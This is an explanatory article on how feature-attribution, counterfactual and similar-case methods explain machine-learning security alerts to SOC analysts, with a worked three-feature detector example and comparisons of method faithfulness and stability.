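# Explainability and analyst trust in machine-learning security alerts

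## What is a machine-learning security alert, and who needs it explained?

A machine-learning security alert is a notice that a learned model has scored a file, network connection, login or message as malicious or unusual. It goes to a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. The model usually outputs a label or a score, which on its own gives the team little basis for deciding whether to close the alert, investigate further or disconnect a colleague's machine from the network. Explanation methods add a reason for the model's output. Whether the alert is correct, whether the reason accurately describes the model, and whether it helps the person reading it are separate questions.

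### From event to response

Take an invented case. A workstation in an accounts department opens a connection to a server outside the company. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the incident guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would call this an event, their word for any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. A sensor writes the connection to a log. Software then turns the log entry and the machine's recent history into features, the measurements on which the detector works. This detector has three, each with a yes or no answer:

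- A, rare destination: almost no other machine in the company has contacted this server.
- B, regular timing: the connections recur at nearly equal intervals.
- C, newly seen process: the program that opened the connection has not run on this workstation before.

The answer to all three questions is yes. Malware that contacts its operator's server for instructions can produce this pattern, and so can a backup program that the IT department installed yesterday.

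The detector combines the answers into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.90. It raises an alert only if the score reaches a threshold that someone in the SOC or at the vendor has chosen. Here the threshold is 0.80, so the connection triggers an alert. At 0.95, the connection would have stayed unread in the log, and at 0.50, many more connections would have been added to the alert queue.

The alert next passes to a security information and event management system (SIEM), software that gathers records from many sensors, links related ones and ranks the results. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite practitioner reports of large companies whose SIEMs take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and whose detection rules raise hundreds to thousands of alerts a shift. Even after this filtering,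 only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large security operations center (SOC) came from real attacks.

The remaining alerts go to triage, the first human decision. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), analysts assess whether an alert is valid, how severe it is and what damage it could do, and sort it as interesting or not interesting. For the workstation, an analyst might look up the program's name, ask whether IT has rolled out new software this week, and search for other machines that contact the same server. Language models now help with parts of this work. The studies reviewed in *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) consistently describe them as aids under human supervision, with little autonomy.

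If the evidence points to malware, the SOC declares an incident, which the NIST guidance defines as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems, or that violates law or security policy. Responders then isolate the workstation, remove the malware and restore normal service. They also look for the same traces on other machines. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave the incident running there unnoticed. The team often returns to the analysis when it finds something new at this stage.

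### The people along the way

No two of the thousands of SOCs are organised in exactly the same way, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from MITRE, a US not-for-profit research company. Many sort their analysts into levels or tiers, usually three but sometimes four. Casoria and colleagues found these levels in vendor documents, job descriptions and practitioner writing, but not in any formal standard. Job titles therefore vary more than the work does, so a person's work is a better guide than their title to what they need from an explanation.

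Front-line analysts triage the alerts. They are often in their first two years on the job and work from written playbooks. *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a paper on a conversational assistant for security staff, describes a shift that starts with a briefing on unfinished cases and ends with a report on those still open. During the shift, analysts typically have little or no authority to act on a suspicious event, so they open a case and escalate it. They need enough explanation to decide quickly whether to close an alert or escalate it.

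The incident responder receives the case. In *SAIBERSOC* (2020), which proposes testing SOCs by injecting synthetic attacks, second-tier analysts with forensic skills compare the evidence with threat intelligence to identify the attacker. Third-tier analysts design a tailored response if the attack threatens critical operations. A responder wants to know what happened on the machine and where else it happened. It is somewhat useful to know that the rare destination raised the score, but the destination's address and the list of other machines that contacted it are much more useful.

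Detection engineers build and tune the detectors. Some SOCs give this work to a separate group, while *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) assigns the fine-tuning to senior analysts. An engineer cares less about one workstation than about patterns across thousands of alerts, such as whether feature C fires every time the company updates its software.

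Managers decide on money, staff and drastic measures, such as shutting down a critical service. They need a reason they can defend to people outside the SOC. Ndichu and colleagues note documented disagreement between managers and analysts over priorities and over how well the tools work. An auditor asks, perhaps months later, whether the team acted properly on what it knew. Nelson and colleagues don't list auditors among their response roles, but they recommend that teams record their actions during an investigation and protect the integrity of the record. For an alert from a learned model, a usable record would have to include the model version, threshold and feature values from when the alert was raised, since all of these may have changed by the time of the audit.

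### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

How much explanation comes with an alert depends first on the kind of detector. The university course page *Analyse* distinguishes misuse detection, which describes malicious patterns and alerts on a match, from anomaly detection, which describes normal behaviour and alerts on a mismatch. Signature rules and supervised classifiers are both misuse detection, but they differ sharply in what an analyst can learn from them.

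A signature rule raises an alert when a condition written by a person is met, for example when A, B and C are all true. The condition is the complete reason for the alert, and anyone with access to the rule can check it against the log. The analyst may still be puzzled, because the rule does not record why its author thought the combination was dangerous. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Some of them found rules complicated and hard to read, especially rules written by other people, and one manager's solution was to find the rule's author.

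A supervised classifier learns from samples that people have labelled malicious or benign. A score of 0.90 means, roughly, that the workstation's connection resembles the malicious samples more than the benign ones. The training procedure, not a person, sets the parameters that determine which similarities count. The resemblance may also rest on an accident of the training data that has nothing to do with attacks.

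An anomaly detector learns from ordinary activity, usually without labels, and scores new activity by how far it differs from that norm. At most, its alert can indicate that a connection is unusual for a particular workstation, perhaps with the measurement that departed furthest from the norm. The detector isn't trained to distinguish an attack from a new backup program. According to the NIST guidance, "Anomalies may have benign or malicious foundations."

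Most SOCs in the interviews by Mink and colleagues combine rules with learned models. Rules handle most previously seen behaviour, over 90% of detection by one researcher's estimate, and the models handle the smaller share of behaviour that nobody has seen before. If that division is typical, the alerts that arrive without a written reason also tend to be the ones analysts have the least experience with.

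### The vocabulary of explanation

A local explanation concerns a single verdict, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. "The rare destination contributed most to this score" is a local explanation of the workstation alert. "Across all connections, a newly seen process raises the score most" is a global explanation of the detector. Three yes/no features allow only eight inputs, so an eight-row table could list this detector's output for every input, and one could check any explanation against it. Many real detectors take thousands of features, which is too many for such a table.

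The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. Some models are interpretable by design, so a person can read the model's own computation as the explanation. Examples include a points sheet that adds a fixed amount for each yes and a small decision tree. For models too large or tangled to read, such as neural networks, a separate method computes a post-hoc explanation after the verdict. This may be a feature attribution, which gives each of A, B and C a number for its contribution to the 0.90. It may also be a counterfactual, which describes a similar input with a different outcome. For example, with irregular timing, the score would have fallen below the threshold. A third option is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, whose rules the analyst reads instead.

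Whether a model is interpretable by design depends on its size and how its features are labelled, as well as on its type. In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023) count decision trees as interpretable only when they are small. They describe a malware tool that let analysts follow individual paths through a forest of about 100 trees, but judge that this made the model no easier to understand. In other studies, researchers had made readable models unreadable by replacing the feature names with integers.

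### Whom the explanations are for

Nadeem and colleagues went through more than 300 papers and sorted 75 of them by who uses the explanation and for what. They distinguish three stakeholders. Model users, such as analysts, work with the output of a finished detector. Model designers build the detector and check it. Adversaries want to defeat it. Between them these people have four purposes:

| Purpose | Stakeholder | In the workstation case |
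|---|---|---|
| Assistance with decisions | Model user | An analyst reads the reasons for the 0.90 and decides whether to escalate |
| Verification of the model | Model designer | An engineer checks that the detector relies on sensible features |
| Verification of the explanation | Model designer | An engineer checks that the stated reasons match the detector's behaviour |
| Offensive use | Adversary | An attacker learns that regular timing raises the score, and varies the intervals |

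The scheme fits analysts, responders and detection engineers well. Managers and auditors have no clear place in it, perhaps because researchers have seldom built explanations for them.

Helping model users is the most common purpose, at 58% of the reviewed works. Yet only 14% of the works include a user study, and the median study has 8 participants. In six cases, the same explanation was meant for both users and designers, who often work in different departments or companies and differ in what they know about machine learning. Another 17 works named no intended reader. Nadeem and colleagues conclude that many applications show little understanding of how they might fit into analysts' work. In this set of papers, the explanations have mostly been judged by people who are not the intended readers. The papers were hand-picked and none is later than 2022, so the percentages are better evidence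 that this is a habit in the field than of exactly how common it is.

The same review includes a worked example for designers. Nadeem and colleagues trained a classifier to find botnet traffic (traffic from machines under an attacker's remote control) in CTU-13, a public dataset of network connections. It reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign connections. Feature attributions then showed that it relied heavily on the connection's start time and on its source port, a number that the operating system assigns more or less arbitrarily. These features helped because the infected machines in the dataset had been active at particular times and on a small set of ports. When the researchers moved the start time of one benign connection four weeks back, the classifier's output went from 65% malicious to 94% benign. Without the two features, the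 classifier's balanced accuracy dropped to 74.4%, and that of a small decision tree dropped from 83.6% to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers reasonably call this an improvement, since the lost accuracy would not have carried over to another network. The lower figures still come from the same laboratory data, so they do not measure how well the detector would work in a real SOC.

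### Correct, faithful, useful

The botnet classifier was often right on its test data, but the attributions exposed bad reasons behind its right answers. NIST's (2021) report on principles for explainable AI separates two qualities of an explanation: "explanation accuracy" means that it correctly reflects how the system produced its output, and "meaningful" means that the intended user can understand it. An explanation with the first quality is faithful. A useful explanation must be slightly more than meaningful, because an analyst may understand a statement and still be unable to act on it. For the workstation alert, a correct verdict, a faithful explanation and a useful explanation are three separate requirements, and the alert can fail any one of them while meeting the other two.

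Suppose first that the program is the new backup client. The detector scored the connection at 0.90 because of A, B and C, and the explanation lists exactly those reasons and the program's name. The analyst recognises the name, finds the IT department's rollout notice and closes the alert within a minute. The explanation was faithful and useful even though the detector's verdict was wrong.

Now suppose that the program is malware and the explanation lists regular timing as the main reason, but the detector actually relied on A and C and would have given nearly the same score without the timing. The analyst checks the timing, sees a call to an outside server every ten minutes, and has the machine isolated. The verdict was correct and the explanation helped the analyst, but it was false as an account of the model. It could mislead the detection engineer into believing that the detector is sensitive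 to timing and retiring a separate rule that checks for it. Such errors are hard to spot from the explanation alone. On 140 connections from the botnet data, two widely used attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, had a disagreement rate of 25.5% on the three most important features, by Nadeem and colleagues' measure. That rate does not show which method is less faithful to the model, or whether both are unfaithful.

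In a third version, the program is again malware and the attribution is accurate to two decimals, but the screen shows it as "f1: 0.41, f2: 0.12, f3: 0.27", with no destination, program name or times. The verdict is correct and the explanation is faithful, but the analyst can't use it and has to start over from the raw logs. An engineer who knew the feature codes could have used the explanation.

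In daily work, people readily substitute one of these qualities for another. A security engineer told Mink and colleagues that an explanation that matches expectations means the model is right, and that an unexpected one suggests a false positive. That test fails for the backup client, because a rare destination, regular timing and a new process are just what an analyst expects of malware.

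## How do methods work out why a sample or event was flagged?

Most post-hoc explanations of security alerts are feature attributions. A detector f takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns a score f(x). An attribution method returns a list of the same length, r = (r₁, …, r_d), where rᵢ is the relevance of feature i to that score. Positive values count towards the verdict and negative values against it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared six ways of computing r: gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. These methods need different access to the model and define the absence of a feature differently, so two of them can give different numbers for the same alert even when both are computed correctly.

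The workstation alert is small enough to check this by hand. Its detector gives these scores for the eight combinations of its yes/no features A (rare destination), B (regular timing) and C (newly seen process):

| Features present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The alert is the last column, and the threshold is 0.80.

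### Working back through the network

The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly:

rᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Software computes all the gradients in one backward pass, which requires access to the network's parameters and gives the same result every time. The method never removes a feature, so it doesn't need to define what an absent feature is.

A yes/no feature can't change slightly, so the detector must also have a score for values between no (0) and yes (1). Suppose it computes

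f = 0.02 + 0.08A + 0.18B + 0.03C + 0.42AB + 0.02AC + 0.07BC + 0.08ABC,

which reproduces all eight scores. At the alert, the gradients are 0.60 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.20 for C. They add up to 1.55, although the score is only 0.90, because each feature's gradient includes the whole of every term that it shares with another feature.

Gradients can also miss a feature altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a feature value of 2, the gradient is zero even though the feature produced the entire score. A detector's score may well be similarly flat when it is already close to 0 or 1.

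Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline stands for the absence of all features. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the feature now gets full credit of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Programs replace the integral with a sum over points on the line, and 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of that difference. The method is deterministic, but it needs access to gradients and one backward pass per point.

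The recommended baseline for Integrated Gradients has a score near zero and carries no signal of its own. For the workstation detector, a connection with none of the three features is an obvious choice, and it scores 0.02. With that baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 0.327 to feature A, 0.452 to B and 0.102 to C. Many security models have no obvious baseline, so people often use a vector of zeros, which may not correspond to any real file.

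LRP starts with the whole score at the output and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit of the network divides the relevance it holds among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight on the link from unit i to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 0.90 and received contributions of 2, 3 and 1, it passes back 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15. The total relevance stays the same in every layer. Warnecke and colleagues used a variant that adds a small constant ε to the denominator, because the division becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. LRP is deterministic and takes a single backward pass, but it requires the parameters, the layer structure and a suitable rule for each type of layer.

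LRP has no explicit baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that in simple networks without bias terms, the ε variant reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input, a one-step version of Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline. In such networks, this variant therefore implicitly treats a value of zero as meaning that a feature is absent. DeepLIFT, a related method, makes the baseline explicit by passing back differences from a reference input that the user supplies.

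Sources disagree somewhat about how much LRP depends on a network's internal wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues show two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different attributions from LRP and from DeepLIFT. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this result and adds that SHAP doesn't have the problem. Sarpong and Commey count LRP as independent of the wiring under standard rules and for certain architectures. The counterexample is reason enough not to assume this independence for a given detector. Without it, a vendor could retrain a model, get exactly the same verdicts, and still send analysts different reasons for them.

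### Querying the detector from outside

A SOC that buys detection as a service may see only the detector's scores. LIME, SHAP in its general form and LEMNA still work in that case. They make altered copies of the input, ask the detector to score each copy, and fit a simpler model to the results.

LIME fits a weighted linear model g by minimising

Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the model simple. The coefficients of g are the attributions. In the version that Warnecke and colleagues ran, an absent feature is one set to 0, and each explanation used 500 random copies. A second run draws other copies and may return other numbers.

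For the workstation there are only eight possible copies, so random sampling doesn't affect the result. Without a penalty and with equal weights, the coefficients are 0.32 for A, 0.445 for B and 0.095 for C. If each missing feature instead halves a copy's weight, they become 0.41, 0.54 and 0.13. The detector is the same in both cases, and only the definition of "nearby" has changed. The equal-weight surrogate also gives the alert a score of just 0.73, which is below the threshold, so it wouldn't have raised the alert and is a doubtful explanation of why the detector did.

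The fit can fail completely if the copies all get nearly the same verdict. Warnecke and colleagues show a harmless Android app for which SHAP, which also fits a regression to altered copies, returned only zeros. Switching off features at random had apparently not made the app look malicious, so there was no variation in the verdicts for the regression to fit.

### The Shapley values of the workstation alert

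SHAP takes its attributions from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payout among players. Here the features are the players, and the payout is the rise in the score. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the features already present. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before i. In plain terms, the formula switches the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds.

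Three features have six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| B, C, A | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| C, B, A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | **0.327** | **0.452** | **0.102** |

Before rounding, the averages add up to 0.88, the difference between the alert's score of 0.90 and the score of 0.02 for a connection with none of the features. They match the Integrated Gradients result because the detector's formula only adds and multiplies yes/no features. For other functions, the two methods can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley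 value splits it evenly between the two. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

In the column for A, the feature adds 0.08 to the score when it comes first and 0.50 or 0.60 once B is present. B alone adds 0.18. Together, A and B add 0.68, which is 0.42 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra 0.42 is the 0.42AB term in the detector's formula, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two features. It makes up 54% of the 0.778 credited to A and B. The share is 64% for A and slightly under half for B, though most of B's credit comes from combinations once those with C are included.

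A list such as "B 0.452, A 0.327, C 0.102" shows none of this. If the timing were irregular, the score would fall to 0.15, but an analyst who treats the numbers as separate points would expect it to fall only to about 0.45. The detector gives a rare destination by itself a score of only 0.10, but the list makes one look fairly suspicious.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features. Other methods do, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe. It extends the calculation to groups of features and would here credit A and B as a pair with about 0.45. Reporting interactions makes the explanation longer. For example, a detector for malicious PDF files that Warnecke and colleagues tested has 135 features and therefore 9,045 pairs.

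### What counts as absent

All of these figures assume that "absent" means "no". If the workstation runs scheduled jobs, regular timing is normal for it, and the sensible baseline is a connection with B alone, which scores 0.20. The rise to explain is then 0.70, of which A gets 0.55 and C gets 0.15. B was at the top of the list and now gets nothing, although the detector and the alert haven't changed.

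SHAP tools often fill in missing features with values from background examples instead of one fixed baseline. They may draw those values from any background example, or only from examples that match the sample on its remaining features. The two versions agree only if the features are independent, and features of network traffic seldom are. According to Sarpong and Commey, some researchers prefer the first version because it isolates what the model does with each input, while others object that it makes the model score combinations that never occur. The first version seems better for an engineer debugging a detector, since the engineer also wants to know how the model responds to odd inputs. An explanation should include which version produced it.

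Exact calculation needs 2^d values of v and becomes infeasible above about 20 features. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore samples combinations and fits a weighted regression to them. The weights are chosen so that using every combination would give exact Shapley values. TreeSHAP uses the structure of a tree-based model to calculate exact values in time proportional to TLD², for T trees of L leaves and depth D. Other versions are designed for neural networks. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) used one of these in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* to explain a neural network that classifies real SOC alerts. Warnecke and colleagues used KernelSHAP. An analyst who sees "SHAP" on a screen therefore can't tell from the name alone what access the tool had to the model or whether its numbers depend on sampling.

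### A surrogate built for security data

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argue that a single linear model suits security data poorly. The boundary between malicious and benign may curve even close to the input, and in program code the meaning of one instruction depends on its neighbours. LEMNA therefore fits a mixture of K linear models:

f(x) ≈ Σₖ πₖ(βₖ·x + εₖ)

Here πₖ is the weight of model k, βₖ holds its coefficients, and εₖ is random error. A constraint called fused lasso limits how much the coefficients of adjacent features may differ:

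Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ S

With a small S, neighbouring features get nearly the same coefficient and enter the explanation as a group.

LEMNA makes copies of a sample x with random subsets of features switched off and collects the detector's output for each copy. It then fits a mixture of linear models to these outputs, starting with guessed parameters and repeatedly assigning the copies to the models and refitting each model to its share. Finally, it picks the linear model that best matches the detector's decision boundary near x and ranks the features by that model's coefficients. In one case, Guo and colleagues examined a network that finds where functions begin in compiled programs. LEMNA highlighted the bytes of a standard pair of opening instructions, which reverse engineers already use to find where functions begin.

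Grouping makes sense only if the features have a meaningful order. For detectors with unordered features, Warnecke and colleagues set S so high that the constraint had almost no effect. Grouping also doesn't reveal joint effects, because the model still just adds the contributions of neighbours that share a coefficient. Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA for higher fidelity than LIME, but it scored lower than LIME in tests by Warnecke and colleagues.

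### Access, chance and running time

Warnecke and colleagues measured the running times below, in seconds per explanation, on an ordinary server processor. Drebin+ classifies Android apps from thousands of features such as requested permissions. DAMD reads an app's raw instructions, which can number more than half a million.

| Method | Access needed | Meaning of "absent" | Role of chance | Drebin+ | DAMD |
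|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Parameters | Nothing removed | None | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Integrated Gradients | Parameters | Chosen baseline, often zeros | None | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| LRP | Parameters and layers | Implicitly zero in simple networks | None | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| LIME | Scores only | Set to zero | Choice of copies | 0.031 | 0.74 |
| SHAP (KernelSHAP) | Scores only | Zero or background values | Choice of copies | 9.1 | 4.5 |
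| LEMNA | Scores only | Set to zero | Choice of copies, starting guess | 4.6 | 690 |

The times for the last three methods exclude making and scoring the copies, so the real gap is wider. The hardware is old, so the ratios are more informative than the seconds. Eleven minutes for one LEMNA explanation would be too slow for triage, though an engineer studying a single puzzling sample might accept it.

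People who lack a detector's parameters can also query it many times, train a copy on its answers, and apply a white-box method to the copy, whose parameters they know. When Warnecke and colleagues tried this, about 70% of the ten most relevant features matched those of the original for Drebin+, and about 55% for the PDF detector. The black-box methods matched less closely, but an analyst using this approach would still be reading an explanation of the copy rather than the original detector.

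### Counterfactuals and impossible changes

*SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual as the closest instance with the opposite prediction. A counterfactual therefore shows the smallest change that would alter the verdict. The method searches for the x′ that minimises a distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.80. The search can use scores alone or follow gradients, and it needs no baseline, but somebody has to choose the distance measure.

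For the workstation, removing any one feature would prevent the alert. The score falls to 0.30 without A, 0.15 without B and 0.70 without C. If distance is the number of changed features, all three removals are equally close to the original event. C has by far the smallest Shapley value, but the alert still depends on it. C is also the feature most likely to change by itself, because the program will no longer be new to this workstation the next time it starts. The same traffic would then score 0.70 and not trigger an alert. An engineer would want to know this, but the Shapley values don't show it.

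A rule can express the same fact. Anchors, a method that Sarpong and Commey include as a borderline case, searches for conditions under which the verdict holds with high probability, whatever the other features are. In this example, the only rule that guarantees an alert is "A and B and C".

In real security data, many of the changes that a counterfactual search proposes are impossible because a program's features depend on one another for the program to run. For example, Warnecke and colleagues found the same run of instructions in every sample of the Android malware family GoldDream. It includes a method call followed by an instruction that stores the call's result, and Android requires the second to come directly after the first. A counterfactual that deletes the call but keeps the storing instruction doesn't correspond to any valid app. Warnecke and colleagues make a similar point about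 attacks on explanations, where they expect direct changes to such inputs to break the code or cause invalid behaviour.

Other proposals describe a valid program that no longer does the same thing. The malware family FakeInstaller makes money by secretly sending text messages to premium numbers, and the permission to send messages is a highly relevant feature in Drebin+. Without that permission, the app might well be classified as benign, but it could no longer carry out the fraud. An engineer can learn something about the model from this change, but the SOC would not encounter such a version of the malware.

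The features of a network flow must also be arithmetically consistent. Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 6,000 bytes, so its mean packet size is 600 bytes. A search that treats these three features as independent may change the mean to 60 and leave the other two alone, but no flow can have those values. Changing the total to 600 bytes would make them consistent. A total of 200 bytes, even with a matching mean, would be impossible if the flow uses TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, because ten packets need at least 400 bytes for their headers.

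One remedy is to restrict the search to changes that can occur, which requires someone who knows the file format or protocol to specify the limits. The altered copies in LIME, SHAP and LEMNA have the same problem, but it is less noticeable because the analyst sees only the final coefficients, not the impossible programs used to compute them.

### Similar past cases

An explanation can also consist of real events. The tool stores past alerts as vectors and returns the ones nearest to the new alert, along with their outcomes. If it picks the nearest event with the opposite verdict, that event is a counterfactual known to be possible because it has already happened.

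What such a list explains depends on how the tool measures distance. If it compares raw features, the neighbours show which alerts look alike, and the list would be the same whichever model had raised them. If it compares the values in a late layer of the detector's network, the neighbours are the alerts that the detector treats as alike, which is evidence about the model. The raw-feature list may still be more useful in triage. If the tool compares only A, B and C, all alerts like the workstation's are at distance zero from each other, so the list would mix backup programs with malware. To separate them, the tool would also have to compare program names and destinations.

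Kalakoti and colleagues used data that already included a measure of similarity. Over 60 days, a system at Tallinn University of Technology grouped alerts from an intrusion detector and scored each group from 0 to 1 on its similarity to others in its cluster. The university's analysts named five features that matter most in judging an alert, and three of them concern its relation to the clusters. Kalakoti and colleagues also mention earlier systems that classify an alert by how close it is to the core of a known cluster, or that present the closest cluster as the explanation.

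### From the model to the world

An attribution divides up a detector's score relative to a baseline, so "regular timing: 0.452" measures how much the timing contributed to the score. It doesn't show what happened on the workstation or whether malware caused the timing. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data came about, and that people rarely state those assumptions. For example, JavaScript appeared in 88% of the PDF detector's malicious files and 6% of its harmless ones, and attackers do use JavaScript to run their code. Fonts appeared in 98.4% of the harmless files and 20.8% of the malicious ones, and the model counted them strongly in a file's favour. But adding a font to a malicious PDF may lower its score without making the file any less dangerous.

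A counterfactual comes closer to a causal claim because it states what would happen after a change, but it applies only to the detector's verdict. If the workstation's program is malware and its operator varies the intervals between connections, the score drops to 0.15 and the infection continues. Past cases include facts from outside the detector, such as what investigators concluded, but only about other machines. If nine similar alerts were attributed to backup software, that explanation becomes more plausible for a tenth, unless an attacker is imitating backup software or the earlier investigators were wrong. To find the cause on this workstation, an analyst has to examine the program, ask who installed it, or shut it down and see whether the connections stop.

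## How faithful and stable are explanations of malware and intrusion detectors?

A security team can test whether an explanation is faithful without knowing whether the alert was right, because the test compares the explanation with the detector's behaviour. The most common test removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the detector's score falls. Researchers have used this test to compare explanation methods on malware, network traffic, logs and domain names. The methods differ widely in every comparison, but a method that comes first in some studies comes last in another. The result can also depend on how the tester removes the features.

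### Six criteria

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for judging explanation methods in security. The one closest to fidelity is descriptive accuracy. The tester sets the k most relevant features to zero and records the score that remains for the original verdict:

DA_k(x) = f(x with x₁ = … = x_k = 0)

Here the features are numbered from most to least relevant. A low remaining score means that the explanation found features the detector needed.

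The workstation alert has a score of 0.90. Removing the regular timing (B) leaves 0.15, and removing the newly seen process (C) leaves 0.70. An explanation that ranks B first therefore does better at k = 1 than one that ranks C first. Working down the whole list gives a curve:

| Ranking | Nothing removed | Top feature removed | Top two removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
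| C, A, B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The area under the curve, scaled to a width of 1, is 0.22 for the first ranking and 0.45 for the second. The test would also show that the earlier explanation, with timing as the main reason, was misleading, because removing B would hardly have changed that detector's score.

Descriptive accuracy checks only the order of the features. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley values all rank the workstation's features B, A, C, so they all get the same curve, even though B has a gradient of 0.75 and a Shapley value of 0.452. An analyst who also relies on these numbers is using information that the test does not check.

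The second criterion is sparsity, because a person can examine only a few features. Warnecke and colleagues scale the relevance values to between −1 and 1 and measure how many are close to zero. For one sample of the GoldDream malware, LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions a relevance above 0.2, while LRP gave only 14, which an analyst could check in an afternoon. But a method that highlights a few irrelevant features is also sparse, so sparsity is useful only when combined with descriptive accuracy.

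Completeness means that a method produces a usable explanation for every input, and is unrelated to the Integrated Gradients property of the same name. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can fail here, as SHAP did when it returned only zeros for a harmless app. These methods fit a regression to altered copies of an app. This can sometimes work if 5% of the copies get the opposite verdict, but only 31% of the harmless apps in the Drebin+ data reached that share. Switching off a few suspicious features often makes a malicious app look harmless, but switching off features seldom makes a harmless app look malicious. The problem therefore mostly affects apps that the detector let through, whose explanations an engineer needs after a missed attack.

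An explanation method is stable if repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation. Warnecke and colleagues measured stability as the share of top features that two runs have in common. When they ran LEMNA twice on the same PDF file, some of the most relevant features in the first run received very little relevance in the second.

An explanation method is efficient if it doesn't delay the expert's work. LEMNA took about an hour on the largest Android app. The last criterion, robustness, is whether the explanation still matches the verdict after an attacker makes a small change to the input. Warnecke and colleagues judged robustness from published attacks and rated all six methods weak.

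### Six methods on four detectors

The 2019 comparison used four neural networks: Drebin+ and DAMD for Android malware, the PDF detector, and VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ source code. The networks had four to six layers and were 91% to 99% accurate on their original datasets. In the table, the four middle columns give the area under the descriptive-accuracy curve, where lower is better. The last column gives the average overlap between runs, where 1 means identical top features.

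| Method | Drebin+ | PDF detector | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.353 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.279 |

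On Drebin+, Integrated Gradients scored 0.446 and SHAP 0.891. SHAP's higher score means that the detector mostly kept its verdict after losing the features SHAP ranked highest, so it can't have depended much on them. On DAMD, only Integrated Gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal substantially affected the detector's output.

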